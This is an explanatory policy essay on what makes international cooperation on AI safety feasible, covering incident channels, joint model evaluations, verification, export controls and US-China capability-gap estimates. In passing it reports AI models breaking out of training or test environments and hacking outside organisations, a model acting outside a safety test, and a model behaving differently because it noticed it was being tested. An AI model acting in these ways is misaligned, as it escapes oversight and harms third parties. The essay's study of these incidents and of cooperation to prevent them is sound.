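# What Makes International Cooperation on AI Safety Feasible: Capability Gaps, Compute Access, Verification, Law and Domestic Politics

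## What cooperation on AI safety consists of and when it is feasible

International cooperation on AI safety is work that two or more governments do toward the shared aim of keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. The harms that concern them include people using AI to build weapons or break into computer networks, and AI systems acting on their own in ways that nobody authorised. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and in the same month set up a state body, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Ten other countries have since founded similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes. Much of the debate concerns what the United States and China could do together, because they are the two leading AI powers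 and also strategic rivals.

### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Scholars define coordination, collaboration and cooperation differently. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers workable definitions. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue a shared goal jointly. Cooperation covers both.

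Their example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union reaffirmed their "shared intent" to guide AI so that it does good. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. The ministers also said they planned to share best practices and test datasets "as appropriate" through their AI safety institutes or other relevant bodies, but set no date.

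An example of collaboration is the pair of joint tests that the American and British institutes ran in late 2024. They first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, and then o1, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the first test in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, OpenAI let both institutes use o1 for a limited period before release, each institute ran its own tests in agreed subject areas, and OpenAI received the findings before the public did.

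The results show the value of a partner, because the two institutes working alone would have formed different views of whether o1 was better at hacking than other models. On 40 public hacking challenges chosen by the American testers, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. NIST warns, however, that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. Although the two countries are very close allies, Britain kept its findings on biology out of the public account of both tests.

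### Frontier models, compute, weights and export controls

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking its developer.

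An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The United States applies such controls to the most advanced chips, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it designed them explicitly to protect its advantage in AI.

### Forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding

A shared statement, such as the one from Seoul, requires little more than a signature. Exchanging published knowledge requires time and expertise but no disclosure of secrets. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which appeared in May 2024, was a joint effort of 30 countries, including the United States and China. Individual researchers go further than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety research than any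 other country, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

Governments find it harder to warn each other of incidents, because they have to disclose something embarrassing quickly, perhaps before their own experts know what happened.

Common testing protocols require governments to agree on how to test models, after which each can test its own at home. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed its first guidance on such testing in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance so that the test does not understate what the model can do.

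In joint tests, participants also get access to an actual model. The same network has run three such exercises. The latest was on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI lists nine participants, including Singapore and Kenya. The list omits the United States, though it belongs to the network.

Partners doing joint research on shared compute would have to pay for, staff and guard a common facility. Bucknall and colleagues compare the idea to the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station, but they also mention the ITER fusion project, which is nine years behind schedule.

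Verified limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation, in which a state gives up something it could otherwise do and lets a rival check that it has. The precedents come from arms control. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet specialists worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear commitments. Methods for verifying how a state uses its AI chips were at an early stage when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

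This ordering is rough. Rivals can find it easier to agree on a protocol than to admit to an accident, since a protocol mostly records what everyone already knows. Governments can also take up several forms of cooperation at once, as Britain and Canada did in the partnership they renewed in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists information on frontier risks, best practices in evaluation and technical standards, with staff exchanges and coordinated tests still to be explored.

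### Why rivals cooperate, and what they fear

Some AI risks cross borders regardless of domestic policy. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Models including Kimi-K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, have since acted outside the bounds of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. No state can deal with such events alone if the model runs in one country and the victim is in another. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for the two countries to work together on shared vulnerabilities, including cybersecurity.

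Rivals also want to avoid misreading each other. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, with sensor resolution fixed in advance, so that they did not have to guess at troop movements. AI creates a similar need. If a country's hospitals go offline after an intrusion by a foreign model, its government may have only hours to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

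Countries also cooperate to share costs, as they did to build the International Space Station. This motive is probably weaker for the United States and China, each of which can pay for a large research programme alone, than for smaller states.

Sometimes one side gives safety technology to the other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and it could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

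Talks can be useful even when they produce no agreement. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety discussions give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably learn from them too, which is one reason others distrust such talks.

The main fear about cooperation is that joint safety work will help a less capable rival catch up, because safety research and capability research overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the answers people prefer, makes a model safer and also improves its performance. Helping a rival catch up is one of four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify. According to the German Marshall Fund, Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while rejecting calls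 to slow frontier development. A government that believes this will see restraint as risky, because its rival may not hold back too.

### What makes a form of cooperation feasible

A form of cooperation is feasible when the parties are able, legally permitted and willing to start it and keep it going. Their ability depends on people, models, chips and methods. Permission depends on each country's laws and the officials who apply them. The parties are willing when everyone who must consent expects enough benefit to accept the drawbacks, including political ones at home.

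The UK AI Security Institute had the staff and methods to test new American models, but it relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, as leading ones had for years. In autumn 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had examined them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official reason was to secure American systems first, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph story reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

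Britain was as able to run the tests in September as in October. A third party's position had changed, and a request was enough to interrupt cooperation between close allies. The episode also shows that companies, as well as governments, must be willing to cooperate. The institute depends on developers' goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

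Whether cooperation is feasible is a different question from whether it is desirable. Two governments might easily exchange techniques for eliciting a model's most dangerous abilities and later regret it, while a verified limit on training might be well worth having but infeasible. Bucknall and colleagues treat the two questions separately. They rank areas of cooperation by risk, judging verification research and work on protocols to be less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations, and leave the size of the benefits to later research.

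### Three sample proposals

Three proposals, each more demanding than the one before, make the conditions easier to compare.

Proposal A is an incident channel through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. Each side names an office that will answer at any hour. They agree on which events require a warning, how soon it must come, what it must contain and what the recipient may do with the information. Neither side hands over models or chips. The difficulty is in defining the incidents and being candid about them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, as both the White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it.

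Proposal B is a joint test of one advanced model by specialists from both states. The developer has to grant access, and the parties have to agree on what they are testing for, who runs which test and who sees the results. The testers do not need the weights, since structured access, in which a partner queries or tests the model under set conditions, can be enough for many purposes. The o1 test is a template for allies, but it does not transfer easily to rivals. The American side used National Security Agency experts for its hacking tests, and they seem unlikely to share findings with their Chinese counterparts. Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner with privileged access could tamper with the test systems or the model itself.

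Proposal C is a verified limit on training. The parties promise not to train models beyond some threshold, such as a maximum amount of computation in a single training run, and let each other check. Each must disclose where its large data centres are and accept some form of monitoring in or around them, and inspectors may learn details of hardware and security unrelated to the promise. C also has the worst downside of the three proposals. Missing a warning under A loses a state some time, but a state that keeps its word under C while the other cheats could lose its position permanently.

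Someone planning any of these has to answer a series of questions, and it saves effort to take them in this order:

1. Which safety work can the parties share without giving a rival something dangerous?
2. How far apart are their AI capabilities, and does the gap make each side more or less inclined to agree?
3. Who will provide the compute, the access to models and the data?
4. What does the law of each country allow to cross the border?
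5. How will each party check that the other is keeping its commitment, and does the commitment need checking at all?
6. How long can the agreement hold once one side sees a gain in breaking it?
7. What will it cost each government at home to be seen cooperating?

A "no" early in the list can end a project before anyone has spent money on lawyers or inspectors. More often, it leads the planner to redesign the proposal, for example by testing an older model or leaving hacking out of the test. The hardest questions also differ by proposal. A, an incident channel, needs hardly any compute, so the third question barely matters. The main work is deciding what the parties may safely disclose and whether their governments can accept the political risk of being seen to disclose it. B tends to run into trouble first over access and the law. C has to pass all seven questions and is most likely to fail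 the fifth and sixth.

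## Choosing safety work that can be shared with a rival

A planner first has to choose which AI safety task to share, because a rival learns far more from tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus than from agreeing on what counts as an accident. Universities and companies already check foreign partners against sanctions lists and ask about military links. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks consider the technology itself, so they named four risks that matter for AI safety research in particular, though they do not claim that the list is complete.

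### The four risks

Joint research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, because a method that makes models safer can also make them more useful, and anyone who learns of it can apply it. A state that wants such gains only for itself has a reason not to join. If the gains would be dangerous in anyone's hands, there is a case against doing the research even alone.

Joint research may also help the rival more than it helps the other state, which mostly worries the leader, the state with the more capable AI. The leader stays ahead if a shared method improves every model equally, but the gap narrows if the leader already had the method and the rival didn't. The rival may also gain from the project's people, knowledge and computers.

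The work may expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country, for example, researchers need to know where its networks are weak.

Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software both sides will use, or run its own projects on shared computers.

### How the four areas compare

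Bucknall and colleagues assessed these risks in four areas where governments already cooperate or experts want them to. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems or data centres. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives their rating for each area and the main reason for it.

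| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system without improving it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of the chips | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and later fake compliance |
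| Protocols | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what they all know | Minimal: the parties can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states can bend standards to their advantage |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use the tools too, but its partners may notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant a backdoor |
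| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: techniques for drawing out a model's full ability add a little | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking use specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: access to a model creates an opening, though partners would probably notice tampering |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the differences between them are small. No area scores above moderate on any of the four risks. Evaluations score one step worse than verification research on three risks and the same on the fourth.

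Verification research and protocols are easier to share with a rival than evaluations are, because the parties can restrict them to things they all know. For example, a verification method checks a developer's claim about how much computation it used to train a model, without revealing how to train a better one. An evaluation is meant to discover something new, which may be valuable to the rival.

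However, the low rating for verification applies mainly to research. Under Proposal C, the verified limit on training, a state would have to let its rival use verification methods in working data centres, which exposes much more than helping to invent them.

### Exceptions within each area

Formal verification is the main exception in verification research. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, and some of its methods, such as model checking, can uncover properties that the developers did not know about. A rival could use such a discovery to improve its own systems. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, these methods were far too weak for language models, so this risk lay mostly in the future. A more immediate concern is that a partner could hide backdoors in verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making this harder by developing the tools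 in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The trouble with protocols is more political than technical. A World Trade Organization agreement directs countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones, so that they cannot use their own to shut out foreign goods. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this lets Chinese actors push standards through the ITU, an international standards body, and then use the agreement to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse the exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work well. But a government negotiating an AI safety standard would have an interest in wording that its own companies already satisfy.

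Some protocols also involve secrets. Governments might want a common standard for guarding model weights, because a stolen model endangers everyone. But a discussion of good defences can easily turn to which ones a laboratory lacks.

Some infrastructure and evaluations are also easy to share with a rival. Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot* are software for running tests on models, and the international network of safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. Sharing such tools reveals little about national systems, whereas sharing a computing cluster gives a partner computing power it could misuse. Tests for false or biased answers require no knowledge of weapons, and tests in many languages benefit from foreign partners who know the languages and cultures.

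A planner should therefore judge each task individually and use its area only as a first guide. For example, testing how well a model answers questions in Chinese is probably safer to share than a detailed standard for protecting model weights, even though evaluations as a whole rate worse than protocols.

### Permissive action links, and why AI is harder

The classic example of safety technology that a state could give to an enemy is the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Sharing it revealed little because the lock was separate from what made the weapon powerful, and adding one did not make a Soviet warhead more destructive.

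Later attempts went less well. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that a lack of earlier contact hindered nuclear safety cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. If the same is true of AI, governments that wait until they urgently need to share a safety method may lack the contacts to do so.

RAND also warns that AI safety methods are often hard to separate from capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Developers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and also to follow instructions and give useful answers, which is what makes the model a good product. An American laboratory that shared a better version of the method with a Chinese one would also be giving it a way to build a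 better model.

The same problem affects scalable oversight, methods that let people or less capable AI systems supervise more capable ones. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers could use these methods to build systems more capable than humans can reliably monitor. They use the term "safetywashing" for justifying research by its safety value when it makes nobody safer on balance.

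This is a serious objection to sharing AI safety research in general, but it weakens the scheme of Bucknall and colleagues less, because their four areas do not include training methods such as learning from human feedback. The scheme therefore leaves out a lot, since many researchers would say that training models to behave well is the core of AI safety. The table does not justify sharing that work.

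How much a rival gains also depends on what it already has. American and Chinese developers have both used human feedback for years. A joint course on the basics would therefore transfer almost nothing, but sharing an unpublished improvement could transfer a lot.

The objection does apply directly to evaluations. To learn how much harm a model could do, testers have to find ways to get its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A government that had shared it early as a testing technique would have given away a substantial advance. "Minimal to moderate" therefore looks too low for new techniques of this kind.

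### A first case: defining an AI incident

Proposal A, the incident channel, needs a common definition of an AI incident. Public incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that journalists do not hear about. Two governments that used the same definition could keep separate records and still compare totals.

Writing the definition would not advance AI anywhere, because a sentence about models that break into computers without permission does not explain how to build one. The definition would not help the rival either, because both governments know from public reports that models have done this.

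Agreeing on which incidents to report poses a small risk to other secrets. If one government insists on a precise threshold for damage to power networks, the other may guess what that government fears or can detect. Broad categories of severity avoid this. The reports governments later send are far more revealing, since they may name a network that attackers can still enter. Bucknall and colleagues say a reporting protocol should specify who receives which information, and for what kinds and sizes of incident.

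A partner could do harm mainly by bargaining for one-sided wording. For example, a rule that only a model's developer has to report incidents would work tolerably for models that run on the developer's own computers. But it would miss much of what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. China is releasing its best models in this form (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026, in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*). An American negotiator would therefore want the rule to cover incidents that a government learns of by other means.

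The two sides may also be thinking of different events. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that a leading Chinese standards body had issued guidelines for AI emergencies that mentioned frontier risks only briefly. By September 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad, China's AI regulator was warning of biological risks and of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. That makes agreement easier than it would have been a year earlier. Agreeing on a common definition for each of the four risks is about as safe as joint work can be.

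### A second case: testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese specialists want to test whether an advanced model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They might run an uplift study, in which one group works on a task with the model and another without it. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps.

The Chinese and American teams would each learn from the study how the other draws out a model's full ability, even though the study itself would not improve the model. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use a reliable score for dangerous ability to measure their progress.

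The larger problem is that the test questions would reveal knowledge about weapons. To write good questions, testers have to know which steps in making a pathogen most people fail at, so anyone who read the questions would learn where to concentrate. Even Britain and the United States kept British findings on biology out of the public account of their joint tests. Finally, visiting testers might tamper with the model or the test systems.

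A full joint test between rivals therefore looks like a poor choice, but the planner can change the design. Bengio and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the testers cannot access the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. They say developers and testers could build secure systems for this, although they still have to decide how much access each test needs and do the engineering. Rival governments would also each have to write their own questions, keep them secret from their partner as well as the developer, and exchange only broad results, such as whether the model passed.

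The partners could also forgo joint testing and agree only on the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Each country would then test its own models. Bengio and colleagues think companies and governments may find it in their own interest to share such thresholds even with competitors. Because this would be coordination rather than collaboration, neither side could see whether the other tested honestly, but it would avoid nearly all the risks of joint testing.

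Rival governments could also cooperate on safety work that doesn't involve AI models. For example, Bengio and colleagues also recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders worldwide. This could stop an attacker regardless of which model they used, and it would give neither government access to the other's AI.

### What American and Chinese researchers already share

In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete, so their chart doesn't show whether China kept that position during much of the recent rivalry over AI.

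More recent figures cover AI in general. Researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also ranks them first, with about 12.4% of international collaboration in the AI fields it covers.

Joint papers by American and Chinese laboratories are a small part of leading AI research. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found 141 such papers at that leading AI conference, compared with 134 out of 4,497 in 2024. Collaboration has stagnated rather than collapsed, since the number of joint papers rose slightly while their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

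China is not always America's main partner in work close to safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that in research on bias in AI systems, the United States had 13 joint papers with China, 29 with Britain, 17 with Canada and 14 with Germany.

None of these newer counts separates out AI safety, so they cannot show whether China still leads there. They show that a planner can find people who have worked with researchers from the rival country. They are weaker evidence about secret or unpublished work, because academics usually collaborate on work they intend to publish anyway.

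### What experts recommend sharing

Several groups have drawn up lists of suitable subjects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) introduced the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would benefit from sharing widely. It compared them to the safety information that the rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share.

The 2026 edition draws on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including contributors from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues name thresholds for unacceptable risk, evaluations of dangerous abilities, incident reporting, standard protocols for AI agents and chip-based methods of checking agreements. They say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often does little or no harm to the parties' competitive positions, a more optimistic view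 than RAND's.

The overlap with Bucknall and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks, because the two lists partly reflect the same people's opinions. The 2026 edition cites their paper to support its areas of mutual interest, and Bucknall, Bengio and at least two of their co-authors contributed to both documents.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, called for emergency preparedness, research on verification and a framework for assuring that AI systems are safe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that, under this framework, developers would have to show their own government that a system will not cross agreed red lines. This protects secrets better than a joint inspection, because a company would not have to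 show a foreign government anything. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai where the scientists turned to misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This topic is closer to the training methods that Bucknall and colleagues leave out.

Policy experts tend to ask for less verification and more testing. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) recommends joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It argues that the two countries can do this without having similar laws.

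At a Brookings Institution discussion in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on loss of control, on how to test models that notice they are being tested, and on sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a model from reaching other computers. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template for now, saying that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and principles.

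Incident reporting has the widest support and carries little risk if the parties start with a definition and public cases. Evaluations are the harder area, but Sheehan's subjects are among the better choices there because they require little knowledge about weapons. Both countries also face the problem these subjects address. Bengio and colleagues report that the testing organisation Apollo Research could not draw reliable conclusions about a Claude model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

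A narrow technical subject may also help keep the talks on course by giving delegates something specific to discuss, such as how their sandbox designs compare. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel recalls that past American-Chinese discussions of AI have turned into exchanges of grievances or stalled over unrelated disputes.

### Adding the benefits

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not assess benefits. This matters because the work that is safest to share may also be the least useful. For example, two governments could spend a year documenting what both already know without changing how companies build AI.

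Biological testing has the opposite problem. It is risky to share, but the possible benefit is large. Bengio and colleagues think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. They report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people will misuse their models for biological weapons, and that other developers are about to release similarly capable models with open weights.

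Joint work is worth doing if its benefit, B, is greater than p × L, where L is the loss if the work leaks something important and p is the probability of such a leak. This means p must be less than B/L. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak would be 20 times as bad as the work is good. The partners should then go ahead only if the chance of a leak is below 5%.

A full joint test with a 10% chance of a leak would be too risky. If keeping the questions secret and reporting only broad results cut that chance to 2%, the test would be acceptable, even if these precautions halved the results' usefulness and so lowered the limit to 2.5%. Real planners will not know any of these numbers well, but they can use the calculation to identify what they need to debate. L is usually the most disputed number because it depends on how much the rival does not already know.

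## Measuring the capability gap and judging what it does to incentives

What a rival would gain from shared safety work depends on how far behind it is. The follower is the state behind the leader, and the capability gap is the difference between what their best models can do. Estimates published in 2026 of the gap between the United States and China range from a couple of weeks to nine months, partly because they measure different things.

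### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare models' scores on the same tests. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. A government can't learn from either percentage how long a lead would last, or what the better model can do that the other can't.

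Calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, is easier to use. An evaluator finds the older American model that best matches a new Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US AI safety institute, used this method on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

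CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91% of the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, the average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of only four months. The most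 likely reason is that leading models improved faster in 2026 than the longer trend. Planners should therefore not use an old rate of progress to convert points into months.

### The gap in 2026

Several other estimates measure the gap as calendar lag. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British estimate for open models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, gave a range in an August letter to the Commerce Department. The most recent figure is from Ahmed’s (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November.

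| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
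| Khanna, August | Chinese and leading American models | Potentially 3 to 6 months |
| Ahmed, November | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

These estimates seemed obsolete in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios reported on the model in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

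A week after the release, the American and British institutes published hacking tests that suggested the opposite. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most capable models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind can still be dangerous.

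Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the gap between US and Chinese models that outsiders can use at the end of 2026. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) appeared only ten weeks before Ahmed warned that China may fall further behind.

### Why the figures can mislead

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters.

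| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

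Judging by mathematics alone, China would appear to have caught up. PortBench shows the widest gap, and it is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers could not have trained their models on its questions. That may partly explain why the gap is wider there, though the test is also harder.

Developers choose which results to advertise. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12. Independent testers have to make choices too. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the two institutes could run.

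The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed, so a figure for open models is only a rough substitute for a figure for China. It would become a bad substitute if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model closed.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because evaluators usually cannot get access to them to compare them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, write that powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside American companies. If those companies' internal models are further ahead than their products, the true gap is larger than the published one. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, and a government that relies on public tests will not know whether they do.

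CAISI also has a stake in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, says CAISI plays a key part in securing American leadership in AI, and a White House plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its numbers could still be accurate, but a Chinese negotiator is unlikely to accept them as neutral. British participation in the Kimi K3 tests helps a little. To agree on a figure, two governments would probably need tests they had both approved, with questions neither side's developers had seen.

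### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only the kind of access that paying customers have, not the stronger model's weights. The developer avoids much of the expensive work of discovering how to produce such good answers.

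Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The company wanted tighter export controls in response. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot in particular of distilling Anthropic's technology.

The Decoder sees some support for this in Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company that copied their answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and few working exploits. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. Chinese developers have also made their own choices, and DW describes how American limits on advanced chips led them to concentrate on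 open models built on "good enough" technology. The test results cannot show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own choices.

How much a follower relies on distillation matters for an agreement because it affects catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that makes its own discoveries could continue at its usual speed. One that depends on distillation would slow down as it ran out of better answers to copy, so it could be six months behind and need much longer than six months to catch up. It would also fall further behind if American companies stopped releasing their best models, even if its own effort didn't change.

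Distillation also affects Proposal B, the joint test of an advanced model. Testers who can query a model without limit can also collect its answers as training data. The partners can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries, logging them, and running the test on the developer's computers so that only the scores are shared.

### Does a small gap make cooperation easier?

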